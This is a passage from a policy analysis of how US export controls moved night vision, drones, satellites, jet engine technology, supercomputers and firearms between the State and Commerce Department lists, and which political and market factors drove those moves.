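The best-known night vision prosecution involved military goggles that were plainly on the munitions list, so it did not arise from unclear jurisdiction. The defendant, ITT Corporation, was the leading maker of night vision equipment for the American armed forces. The Justice Department's *ITT Corporation to Pay $100 Million Penalty and Plead Guilty* (2007) describes how, in 2001, the company sent technical data to China, Singapore and Britain without a license, including information about a filter that protects goggles against lasers. ITT also admitted leaving important facts out of its reports to the government. It was the first major defense contractor convicted of a crime under the Arms Export Control Act.

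The $100 million penalty consisted of a $2 million fine, $28 million in forfeited proceeds, $20 million for the State Department and a $50 million penalty that the government suspended for five years. The government still needed ITT's products, and it let the company reduce the suspended part, dollar for dollar, by investing in better night vision for American troops. According to the *ITT Night Vision Debarment* notice, the State Department barred ITT's night vision division from arms exports, with some exceptions, but did not bar its other businesses.

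In *Statement of U.S. Attorney John Brownlee on the Guilty Plea*, federal prosecutor Brownlee (2007) called the ability to maneuver and fight at night one of the military's most significant advantages. He warned that ITT's crimes threatened to "turn on the lights on the modern battlefield for our enemies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ITT is fined on military exports*. These statements show why officials were reluctant to treat night vision like ordinary electronics, though not how much China gained from the data.

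### The rewrite of Category XII

Export Control Reform was supposed to replace these arguments with measurable limits. The 2012 assessment was part of the preparation for the reform, and the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from it that neither an uncooled array's pixel count nor a tube's generation indicated military use.

In the bureau's figures for uncooled cameras, military-only models made up a larger share at higher resolutions. In 2010, they were about 10 percent of models with up to 111,000 pixels, but 44 percent of those with between 111,000 and 310,000. Resolution would still have made a poor legal limit, because 36 of the 64 models in the higher range were dual-use.

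In May 2015 the State Department proposed a new Category XII that would draw a "bright line" between the lists. It planned to name certain second- and third-generation tubes and thermal detectors, using technical limits. After 120 parties commented, it accepted that civilian products already met those limits. It published a second proposal in February 2016, which drew 38 comments, and a final rule that October.

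The final rule was narrower. For tubes, arrays and camera cores, the State Department dropped the technical limits and controlled only those specially designed for a defense article. In seven other entries, including the one for thermal goggles, it made control depend on whether the developer had designed the product for a "military end user". That term covers armed forces, national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses.

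As under the "specially designed" test, a product stays off the munitions list if the company kept documents proving that it was developed for both civilian and military customers, or for no particular user. Without those documents, use by a military customer is enough to make the product a munition, unless State rules otherwise. A camera designed for factories could therefore come under State's control because an army bought some and the manufacturer had lost the documents. State acknowledged that the rule would cover some civilian products in this way.

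Commenters pointed out that buyers often cannot know what a manufacturer intended years earlier, and that the reform was meant to remove tests based on intent. State agreed that technical limits would be better and called its approach the "second best option", but neither its staff nor the commenters had found numbers that worked for the seven entries. State promised to ask the public for suggestions, but the munitions list still used the military end user test in July 2026.

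State did find workable limits for some products. A mount or resistance to recoil distinguishes a weapon sight from other night vision devices fairly well. State first proposed to control any mobile surveillance system that could locate a target at 5 kilometers. Commenters objected that this would include equipment for border security and for search and rescue, so State changed the test to recognizing a tank at 3 kilometers. The new test is harder to meet, because a system can locate a target from about twice as far away as it can recognize one.

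State did not compromise on other points. It kept every monocular with an autogated third-generation tube on the munitions list, even if the maker had designed it for civilians.

Commerce tightened its own rules at the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016) removed some license exceptions for infrared equipment and required licenses for more sales to military users. Exporting even a 9 Hz camera to any foreign army except Canada's then required a license.

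### Why night vision did not move as a whole

The most obvious reason is the military advantage that night vision gives individual soldiers. Goggles and rifle sights are also easy to steal or resell. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages arms transfers to foreign governments, cites the risk of loss, theft and misuse as a reason for special precautions.

Defense could also block changes to the munitions list. In December 2000, Commerce asked the National Security Council to settle the night vision dispute, but the departments were still debating it in 2002. By contrast, President Clinton personally ended the disputes over satellites and encryption in 1996.

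A small civilian market is a less convincing explanation, at least by 2010. It fits cooled thermal arrays, which were sold mostly to the American military, but not the other main products in the 2012 assessment. In this table, "dual-use" means the manufacturer sold the model for both commercial and military purposes.

| Product | Department in control | Dual-use models, 2010 | Military-only models, 2010 | Foreign competitors |
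|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifier tubes | Mostly State | 52 | 2 | 6 |
| Devices with intensifier tubes | Mostly State | 90 | 20 | 19 |
| Uncooled thermal arrays | Mostly State | 24 | 4 | 25 |
| Uncooled thermal cameras | Split | 271 | 57 | 60 |

Dual-use models outnumbered military-only ones in all four product categories, yet State kept most of the products in three of them. Foreign competition fits the split better than dual use does, because Commerce had its largest role in uncooled cameras, where American companies faced the most foreign rivals. But four categories are too few to prove this, and thermal arrays stayed mostly with State despite having plenty of foreign competitors.

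The companies named 106 foreign competitors in 23 countries, most often Sofradir and Thales in France and Selex in Britain. Eleven of the competitors were in Israel and eight were in China. However, the companies named no supplier of third-generation tubes outside the Wassenaar Arrangement's member countries. American controls could therefore still keep the best tubes from other buyers if allied governments cooperated, whereas Chinese companies were already selling thermal cameras.

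Thermal cameras have since become easier to export. In February 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring licenses for many cameras going to military users in a group of friendly countries. *Export Controls for Cameras Revised*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the bureau had approved thousands of these sales over the previous decade and that the cameras were widely available abroad, including from Chinese factories. The bureau still requires licenses for separate focal plane arrays, probably because a buyer can build one into almost anything, including a weapon sight.

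It is hard to tell how much the controls have cost American companies. European manufacturers faced simpler rules in 2012 and could ship sensors and cameras within the European Union and to seven other countries without individual licenses. American companies exported very few uncooled arrays, and 44 percent of those surveyed bought some of their sensor components from foreign suppliers. Yet American exports of dual-use night vision products rose from 310,389 units in 2007 to 498,406 in 2010.

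Foreign sales of uncooled cameras jumped after the 2009 rule removed some license requirements. U.S. sales, which never required an export license, also jumped, so the rule can explain only part of the growth.

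## How did drones come to be treated as commercial goods?

Between 2020 and 2026, the State Department and the Commerce Department each relaxed its treatment of drones it already controlled. State stopped reviewing large military drones as if they were missiles, and Commerce made the license requirement for civilian drones start at a much longer flight time. Unlike satellites and encryption, drones never moved from the munitions list to the commercial list. Armed drones and other large military drones are still munitions, and most civilian drones were already under Commerce's rules.

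Only the Commerce Department's change made any drones ordinary commercial goods. A company still needs the government's approval to sell an MQ-9 Reaper, a large American military drone, but officials now judge the sale much as they would the sale of a fighter jet.

### Why large drones counted as missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among 35 governments to restrict missile exports, puts its most sensitive items in Category I. These include complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers.

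CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* traces both numbers to a Defense Department working group in June 1983. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear power was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The distance was based on Korea, the most compact region where officials expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A missile there needed a range of about 300 kilometers to be based well behind the front line and still hit targets well beyond it.

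Members promise to apply "a strong presumption to deny" to Category I exports, whatever their purpose, and to approve them only on "rare occasions". They also agree not to export factories for making Category I items. Category II covers less sensitive items, including any other drone with a range of at least 300 kilometers, and governments can decide those exports case by case.

The Category I test depends on how much an aircraft can carry and how far, so it covers unarmed reconnaissance drones as well as armed ones. But the regime exempts aircraft with pilots, even though a fighter jet can also deliver a nuclear bomb. Large drones such as the Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk therefore faced a presumption of denial that an F-16 did not.

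### The 2020 reinterpretation

In 2017, the United States began asking the other members to relax the rules for drones. In March 2018 it proposed treating drones with a top speed below 800 kilometers per hour as Category II, while leaving cruise missiles in Category I. Ford (2020), then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, explained the reasoning in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that slow drones met the 1980s definition of a nuclear delivery system but posed no such threat in practice. He also argued that the presumption of denial kept members out of a growing market and left it to suppliers that cared less about where their drones ended up.

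The members discussed the proposal at several meetings, including five technical meetings and two full annual meetings. The regime changes its rules only by consensus, and some governments would not agree.

On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration, acting alone, announced that it would use its "national discretion" to treat a selected group of Category I drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour as Category II. Ford maintained that this complied with the regime because a government can overcome a presumption, just as a prosecutor can overcome the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. That is a good argument for approving a particular sale after weighing the evidence, but a weaker one for reclassifying a whole group of aircraft, since the guidelines expect Category I exports to be rare.

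The new policy still barred exports of factories and production technology for complete Category I drones and required buyers to get American permission before arming an unarmed drone. Faster drones remained subject to the presumption of denial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Commerce changed its licensing rules to match in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy.

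### Reviewing drones like fighter jets

In January 2025, the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners. The change applied to missiles as well as drones, but it left the presumption of denial in place.

The second Trump administration went further for drones. On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports similarly to exports of crewed fighter aircraft. It would decide each sale under the general policy for conventional arms, which considers nonproliferation but has no presumption of denial. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, Reuters, 2025) reported that the decision made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested that spring.

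No drone left the munitions list, so the 30-day notice that Congress requires for removals did not apply. The State Department still wrote to the main congressional committees on September 3, according to Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025). The policy was easy to adopt, and the next administration could easily reverse it. Senator Tom Cotton urged Congress to make the policy permanent by passing a bill he had introduced with two colleagues that July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to 'Open New Markets,' State Department Says*.

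### Commerce's two rules in 2026

The changes for civilian drones began with an executive order of June 6, 2025, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025). In it, President Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make it easier to export American civilian drones to "foreign partners" that were not foreign adversaries. Commerce's first rule took effect on January 20, 2026, more than four months after the deadline, and a broader one followed on August 13.

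Both rules changed ECCN 9A012, the main entry for nonmilitary drones that can fly beyond the operator's natural sight. The entry classified drones by endurance (how long they can stay in the air), and it covered those with less than an hour's endurance only if they could also fly in gusts of 46.3 kilometers per hour (25 knots). The table lists the license requirements for a civilian customer, assuming the drone has a range under 300 kilometers and no specially controlled sensors.

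| Endurance | Before January 20, 2026 | From January 20 | From August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Outside 9A012; few license requirements | No change | Inside 9A012, but no license for most countries |
| 30 minutes to under 1 hour, able to fly in strong gusts | License for all countries except Australia, Britain and Canada | No license for most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement | No license for most countries |
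| 1 hour to under 3 hours | License for all countries except those three | No change | No license for most countries |
| 3 hours or more | License for all countries except those three | No change | No change |

Even where the table shows a license requirement, exporters could often use an exception for exports to close allies. The January rule extended that exception to some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers, but the missile regime's Category I test still excluded any that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

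In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the wind-gust criterion altogether. It also removed those controls from software and technology for drones below the new threshold. Three kinds of restriction remain:

- **Range.** Missile controls still apply to any drone that can fly at least 300 kilometers, whatever it carries.
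- **Sensors.** Even a drone with a short endurance stays under national security controls if it contains certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation equipment. The law firm Steptoe quotes the bureau's concern that adversaries could otherwise get this equipment by buying cheap drones and taking it out.
- **Military customers.** Exporters need a license to sell even short-endurance drones for military uses or to military users in China, Russia and several other countries.

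The August rule also tightened some controls. The law firm WSGR points out that 9A012 now covers less capable drones than it did before, such as those with an endurance of 20 minutes. Sellers can still export these drones to most civilian customers without a license, but they now have to check more carefully for military buyers in countries such as China, Iraq and Venezuela. The entry still excludes hobby drones that the operator has to keep in sight.

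Military drones that the munitions list does not describe belong in ECCN 9A610, the 600-series entry for military aircraft. The bureau clarified that this entry includes drones and added missile controls for those with a range of at least 300 kilometers. It told manufacturers to consider 9A610 if they had added even one minor feature for a military customer that a civilian version would not have. It also indicated that the ability to perform military reconnaissance, surveillance or combat support could put a drone in this entry.

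Exporters may now use the close-ally exception for some of these military drones, but only if the bureau has approved the particular model and the drone falls below the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometer threshold. Minor parts such as propellers, chargers and carrying cases received lighter treatment.

### A two-hour survey drone before and after

Suppose an American company makes a drone for mapping mines and farms. It carries an ordinary camera and flies for two hours at 60 kilometers per hour, so its range is about 120 kilometers.

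| Customer | August 12, 2026 | August 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor in Canada | No license | No license |
| Surveyor in Germany | License, or the exception for close allies | No license |
| Mining company in Chile | License | No license |
| Civilian mapping firm in China | License | No license, if the drone has no military use or user |
| Chinese army mapping unit | License | License |
| Surveyor in Iran | License | License |

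The Chinese mapping firm is the most surprising case because the President had asked for easier exports to partners, but Commerce relaxed the control for most of the world. Commerce relied on customer checks to keep drones away from the Chinese military. These checks are harder to enforce than a license requirement because the seller usually makes them without the government seeing the transaction first.

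Changing the drone's equipment can change whether it needs a license. If the company fits one of the controlled thermal cameras, it again needs a license to export the drone to Chile. If it adds a radio that only armies use, the drone may belong in 9A610, and the company would need a license or an approved exception even for Germany. If it adds a weapon, the State Department controls the drone as a munition.

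### How good is the evidence of foreign competition?

Both departments justified their changes partly by foreign competition, but for very different aircraft. The evidence supports this justification much better for small civilian drones than for large military ones.

According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), Commerce found that most commercial drones could already fly for more than 30 minutes. Commerce also said that the knowledge needed to build drones that fly for an hour or more was widespread, with universities teaching it openly and open-source communities sharing it. This is a good reason to abandon the 30-minute threshold, but it does not explain why the new one should be three hours rather than, say, 90 minutes.

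China's rules give the three-hour threshold some support. In October 2026, China announced that from November 18 it would require full export licenses for drones with an endurance of three hours or more. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, described a simpler procedure for drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can handle strong gusts, in which exporters file information before each shipment and receive a certificate. A Chinese aviation editor told Chen that some once-sensitive drones had become common in farming and power-line inspection. China may have followed the American threshold, but its officials evidently saw less need to restrict drones below it.

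The Chinese rules also complicate the claim that American companies face unrestricted competitors. A Chinese company selling a drone that can fly for two hours and handle strong gusts now must get a certificate for each shipment, while an American company can send a similar drone to most countries without a license. Still, the certificate is probably a minor obstacle, and Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reported a promise to approve license applications that met the requirements.

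It is less clear that the American controls were preventing many sales. Commerce estimated in the Federal Register that its January rule would reduce license applications by only 30 a year, which does not suggest that much trade was being blocked. But the estimate leaves out customers who never ordered because of the rules, and the January rule was much narrower than the August one.

Dependence on foreign parts appears to be a bigger problem for American manufacturers than export controls. On the same day as the August rule, President Trump announced tariffs of up to 100 percent on foreign drones and parts. The accompanying findings described American manufacturers as heavily dependent on foreign motors, batteries and other components. Looser export rules don't make those components cheaper, and the tariffs may make them more expensive until domestic production grows.

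An unnamed American official told Reuters that the 2025 policy for military drones would stop the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Stone and Catchpole also named Israeli companies among the rivals that often sold under lighter restrictions or none. Neither the official nor Stone and Catchpole gave sales figures to support these claims.

CSIS blames the missile regime's restrictions for the fact that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. It also argues that American refusals to sell drones helped create drone industries in Turkey, Israel and South Korea, and opened the market to China. But the regime was not the only obstacle. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States had withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

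Turkish and Israeli sales are also weak evidence about Category I drones. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I did not cover. The Congressional Research Service found reports of only two other countries exporting Category I drones, China and the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates denied making or exporting any. Some buyers may have bought smaller foreign drones because they could not get large American ones, but nobody has shown how many.

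Newer trade figures also conflict with the idea of a lost market. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*, reported arms-trade data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute showing that the United States and Iran together accounted for 86 percent of military drone exports in recent years. That leaves 14 percent for Turkey, China, Israel and everyone else. But these totals reflect wartime supplies to Ukraine and Russia, so they are a poor guide to who wins ordinary contracts for large drones.

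### Did the changes weaken missile restraint?

Critics of the 2020 decision worried most about its effect on other governments. The missile regime has no means of enforcement, so it depends on each member choosing to forgo profitable sales. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, reported fears that other countries would sidestep the guidelines once the United States had done so. Stohl said the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Senator Menendez, who had also opposed the firearms transfer, predicted that more American weapons would go to governments that abuse human rights. Kimball noted that the decision could benefit Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had been bombing Yemen and whose earlier requests the United States had refused.

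For the next five years, the policy had less effect than either side had expected. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service named only France, Italy, Germany and Britain as recipients of American Category I drones, and all four belong to the regime. That list may omit some deliveries, but Stone and Catchpole also reported that the Emirates and some Eastern European countries had struggled to get the best American drones. CSIS blames the way the State Department carried out the policy. The department's nonproliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance, which added delays and conditions.

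The 2025 decision made Menendez's concern more pressing, because Saudi Arabia was the most immediate beneficiary. There is less evidence that other countries loosened their controls because the United States did. China, the Emirates and Iran are outside the regime, and Iran did not need an American example to supply Russia with drones during a war.

The direct danger from slow drones may also be smaller than their Category I label implies. Some experts have warned for decades that a hostile government could turn a drone into a cruise missile or use one to spread chemical or biological agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that studies by the think tank RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk of such proliferation, and that it is unclear whether any country is trying to turn drones into cruise missiles. It is also unsure how the new American policy will affect proliferation.

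A warning from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, has held up better. In February 2018, he said that an exception for drones could later justify one for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since armies increasingly used those in ordinary warfare too. The United States has not made that exception for missiles, but CSIS now uses much the same reasoning to argue that the country should presume approval when close allies want long-range missiles. One bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for both missiles and drones exported to NATO members and several other allies.

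## Which factors drove these moves?

Growing civilian use and foreign competition usually led the government to consider moving a technology, but they rarely determined when it moved or whether the move lasted. The timing depended much more on who had the power to decide, such as President Clinton in 1996 or Congress in 1998 and 2013.

The table covers the eight main moves between the lists. It leaves out drones, which never changed lists, and supercomputers, which Commerce controlled throughout.

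| Move | Years since previous move | Foreign availability | Civil market | Organized industry pressure | Triggering scandal | Workable parameter | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive satellites to Commerce, 1992 | First move | Some | Large | Yes | No | Yes, nine characteristics | State, under a President's order |
| Some night vision to Commerce, 1994 | First move | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Weak | State, under the same order |
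| Remaining commercial satellites to Commerce, 1996 | 4 | Some | Large | Yes | No | Yes, but the President set it aside | President |
| Jet engine hot-section technology to Commerce, 1996 | First move | Some | Large | Yes | No | No | President |
| Commercial encryption to Commerce, 1996 | 4 (weak software moved in 1992) | Disputed | Growing fast | Yes | No | Weak, because key lengths aged quickly | President |
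| All commercial satellites to State, 1999 | 2 | Some | Large | Yes, against the move | Yes | Not used | Congress |
| Most commercial satellites to Commerce, 2014 | 15 | Wide | Large | Yes | No | Yes, for most types | Congress, then the departments |
| Most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns to Commerce, 2020 | First move | Wide | Large | Yes | No | Yes, caliber and firing mode | State and Commerce |

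The entries for foreign availability and market size are rough judgments, because nobody has measured them consistently across technologies. The eight moves are also a small sample, and they are not independent, since half involve satellites and Clinton made three of them within a year. The table omits technologies that never came close to moving, so it can't show how often foreign competition or a large market made no difference. In the 1990s, civilian demand, foreign supply and lobbying all grew while the Soviet threat disappeared, which makes their effects hard to separate. The most useful cases are therefore those where some factors favored a move and others weighed against it.

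### Foreign competition and civilian markets

Foreign availability was not enough to move a technology off the munitions list. Foreign manufacturers were competing for satellite customers well before 2014, but satellites stayed on the list until then because only Congress could release them. Uncooled thermal arrays also had many foreign competitors, but they mostly stayed under the State Department's control.

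The 1996 transfers also fit this explanation poorly. Under the law at the time, Commerce normally had to drop a national security control if foreign suppliers offered a comparable product in sufficient quantity. GAO reported that a presidential directive exempted satellites and hot-section technology from this rule in advance, and Clinton's encryption order had a similar effect. Exporters of satellites and hot-section technology could still ask officials to consider foreign competition in licensing decisions. But the government had moved all three technologies without accepting that foreign competition should end the controls on them.

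Foreign availability seems to have led more directly to decontrol when the goods were obscure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) removed certain fluorinated silicone fluids from the commercial list because countries outside the arrangement had learned to make them or acquired the expertise. Probably no department or congressional committee cared enough about them to object.

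A large civilian market hasn't reliably moved a technology to commercial controls either. Night vision had a substantial civilian market by 2010, yet the State Department kept most of the equipment on the munitions list. Civilians bought rifles and pistols for decades while both were on that list. A large market does give companies a reason to lobby, so its influence is probably mostly indirect.

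### Why did jet engine technology stay with Commerce?

The hot section of a jet engine is the part exposed to combustion gases, mainly the combustor and parts of the turbine. A hotter engine gives a fighter more performance and an airliner better fuel economy. In January 1997, GAO found that officials and manufacturers agreed that military and commercial hot-section technology were almost impossible to tell apart.

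Defense and State thought a foreign company could use commercial know-how to build a military engine if it accepted a less durable one. But Commerce thought such a company would lack the experience to match American military engines.

Hot-section technology shows that a technology can move without a workable parameter. The review that began in 1990 used nine characteristics to split the satellites but could not settle who should control hot-section technology. In 1996, Clinton moved all the technology for commercial engines, including engines that shared a hot section with a military engine. State kept control of sensitive individual parts, such as turbine blades. Without a parameter for dividing a technology between them, departments can argue for years, as they did over night vision, unless someone above them decides.

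Commerce told GAO that the President had followed a unanimous recommendation from Commerce, Defense and State. GAO replied that the departments agreed only after Commerce had appealed to the President and he had decided.

In 1998, Congress ordered the satellites back to State but left hot-section technology with Commerce. Of these cases, this is the closest to an experiment, because a single earlier decision had moved both technologies to Commerce with most of the same safeguards. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology* noted that allied countries treated both as dual-use, so foreign practice does not explain the difference.

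Military sensitivity doesn't explain these moves either. Defense and State had blocked exports of the most advanced hot-section engine technology, apart from some transfers to allied governments, while State had approved satellite launches in China with conditions. Moving the engine technology also lifted a ban on selling it to China, because the sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings applied to it only while State controlled it.

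The most obvious difference is that satellites had caused a scandal, whereas nothing as prominent as the failed Chinese launches had drawn attention to engines. The engine trade was also much less visible. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology* (2000) counted 112 satellite licenses worth $7.6 billion and 78 hot-section licenses worth $1 million in fiscal 1999. The dollar value of a technology license is a poor measure of its military importance, but it may affect how much attention it gets from Congress.

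Commerce had created a "significant item" control for the two technologies, which required a license for exports to every country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security was still applying it to hot-section technology in 2023. Strict replacement controls may have helped this transfer last, but the satellite transfer did not last even though it had the same control.

### Firearms and the limits of lobbying

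Firearms are a good test of technical explanations because rifles and pistols changed very little while the government changed its policy three times in less than six years. On March 9, 2020, the State Department transferred export control of most of these guns to the Commerce Department (Department of State, 2020). Opponents objected to the likely consequences of more exports. The Arms Control Association (2020) accused President Trump of putting gun makers' profits ahead of global security.

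Under President Biden, Commerce tightened the rules in April 2024 by requiring more licenses and adopting a "presumption of denial" for some exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of Commerce Restores Firearms Licensing Policy of First Trump Administration* (2025). Commerce withdrew those restrictions on September 30, 2025, after Trump returned to office. It also stopped notifying Congress about license applications for certain semi-automatic guns, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025).

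Gun manufacturers and distributors had complained about the 2024 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025) cited their ability to compete abroad as a reason for repealing it. But the Biden administration had heard the complaints and kept the rule, so the change of President explains the timing of the repeal better than the lobbying does.

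Satellite manufacturers had a similar experience. Clinton gave them the move to Commerce they wanted in 1996, but Congress reversed it two years later, even though they still had good commercial reasons to prefer Commerce. Industry pressure seems to work when the people in charge are already sympathetic, and it can also help make them sympathetic. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) describes how the computer industry lobbied for looser controls during the 1992 election campaign. Clinton, who had substantial support from technology companies in California, loosened the controls in his first year.

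The 2024 and 2025 changes did not require 30 days' notice to Congress because they did not move any firearms between control lists. Moving firearms to Commerce had made it easier for later administrations to tighten or loosen the controls.

### How supercomputers outgrew their limits

A clear parameter can go out of date, as happened with supercomputers. In the 1990s, Commerce measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and generally required licenses for those above a set limit. The table lists the main limits but omits some intermediate steps.

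| Date announced | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | The definition of a supercomputer; Japan, the other main supplier, accepted only 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | China, Russia and other countries of concern |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones | The same group |
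| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in that group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in that group |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in that group |

GAO counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, equivalent to doubling it about every ten months.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the limits announced in 1995, an American company would have needed a license to sell any of these desktops to the Chinese army, and to sell the faster models even to a Chinese school.

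Johnston says the controls worked reasonably well until the mid to late 1980s, while supercomputers were few, large and dependent on their makers for support. Later, buyers could link many cheaper, ordinary computers into a cluster. A count of operations did not distinguish these clusters well from the specialized machines that worried the government most.

The government replaced the measure in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that the old formula counted simple operations that ordinary chips performed very quickly. This could overstate a computer's scientific power by as much as a factor of two. The new formula counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight:

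- 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once
- 0.3 for other processors

The result is in "weighted teraflops" (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 unweighted teraflops and an ordinary cluster at 2.5. The bureau chose this limit partly because China already had clusters of ordinary computers among the world's 500 fastest machines.

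The new measure became outdated more slowly. In 2023, the limit rose from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because commercial database servers were getting close to it. The limit had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006, and Wassenaar members expected the latest increase to last only "a few years".

Industry still influenced individual revisions, although the general trend was real. The January 2002 increase began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. The administration told Congress that servers running at about 190,000 MTOPS, with 32 Intel Itanium processors, would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers the administration had named and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

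The State Department replied that buyers could get around the limit by linking smaller computers. That was a better argument than the prediction about servers, although an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had found that clusters did not match the capabilities of single supercomputers.

A scandal over supercomputers broke in 1997, when it emerged that American machines had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and Chinese facilities with possible military links. Johnston reports that this helped critics in Congress tighten the controls that November. The new law required companies to notify Commerce before certain exports and the government to check where the computers went. McLoughlin and Fergusson partly credit the Cox Committee for the tighter controls, but the House did not create that committee until 1998.

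Yet the limit for military buyers in China rose from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in little more than four years after the law passed. Congress had let the President raise the limit as long as he reported to Congress first. The 1998 satellite law took away the President's power to act, which is probably the main reason its effects lasted so much longer. The computer law mostly created procedures, but these have been hard to remove. In January 2001, Clinton said he favored ending the controls but kept them because the law required it. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements, and in 2023 Commerce still had to report to Congress before raising the limit.

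### What starts a move, and what decides its timing?

Over the years, civilian use and foreign competition grow, and technical limits become outdated. These trends give companies and officials reasons to seek a change, but the change has usually followed a political decision that could have come earlier or later.

State and Commerce had been arguing over satellites and hot-section technology since at least 1990. Commerce gave GAO several reasons for the 1996 transfer, including the end of the Cold War and how allies treated both technologies. The only recent one was the December 1995 order that gave other agencies a role in all of Commerce's licensing. The order weakened the argument that moving an item to Commerce would exclude those agencies, and Clinton made his decision three months later.

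Other moves depended on events that had little to do with the technology. Congress reversed the satellite move in an annual defense bill while Clinton faced impeachment. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 1999 when a House bill was about to force it to, and Commerce loosened its drone controls after Trump set a deadline.

A President's involvement is not always enough to move a technology from one control list to another. President George H. W. Bush's 1990 order left the details to the departments that disagreed about them. Hot-section technology did not move, and the compromise on night vision later broke down. President Clinton's 1996 decisions were quicker and more complete because he settled the disputes himself.

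### Coalitions and economic containment

Scholars have mostly studied these decisions as part of American policy toward rivals. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Meijer draws on 199 interviews to explain export controls on China since 1979. He argues that the United States can no longer contain China's military technology as it contained the Soviet Union's, because it has lost much of its ability to restrict what China obtains.

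Meijer describes a "Run Faster" coalition that wanted simpler controls to keep the American defense industry strong, so that the United States could stay ahead of China. He calls its opponents the "Control Hawks". *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* (Alter, 2025) notes that Meijer places the hawks mainly in Congress, with some support from think tanks and from former and career Pentagon officials. Businesses also pushed for simpler controls, but mostly for economic reasons.

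This account helps to explain why the Defense Department supported looser satellite controls in 2012. If excessive controls weaken American suppliers, loosening some of them can serve national security. Alter objects that Meijer portrays supporters of trade as putting profits before security, when many believed that trade would make the country safer. She also points out that the arguments for looser controls were decades old by the time of the Obama reforms. She thinks Defense Secretary Robert Gates's public support was decisive because it made the reforms harder for hawks in Congress to resist.

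Meijer's coalitions best explain the satellite and supercomputer cases. They explain the encryption case less well, because part of that dispute was about whether police could read Americans' messages. They explain little about the firearms case.

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is a history of the allies' Cold War committee on export controls. According to Alter, one of his main arguments is that members weakened the system in the 1970s and 1980s partly by using exceptions to develop export markets. The State Department had calmed European governments in the early 1950s by promising to be generous with exceptions to the embargo. The United States has loosened its own controls in a similar way, through license exceptions for encryption and a new reading of the missile rules for drones.

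Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind reach a different conclusion about the lists themselves in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They argue that controls aimed at a rival tend to expand, even if officials intend to keep them narrow, for three reasons:

- Civilian technology also supports a rival's military.
- Governments use export controls to punish behavior that has little to do with the technology.
- Politicians compete to look tough.

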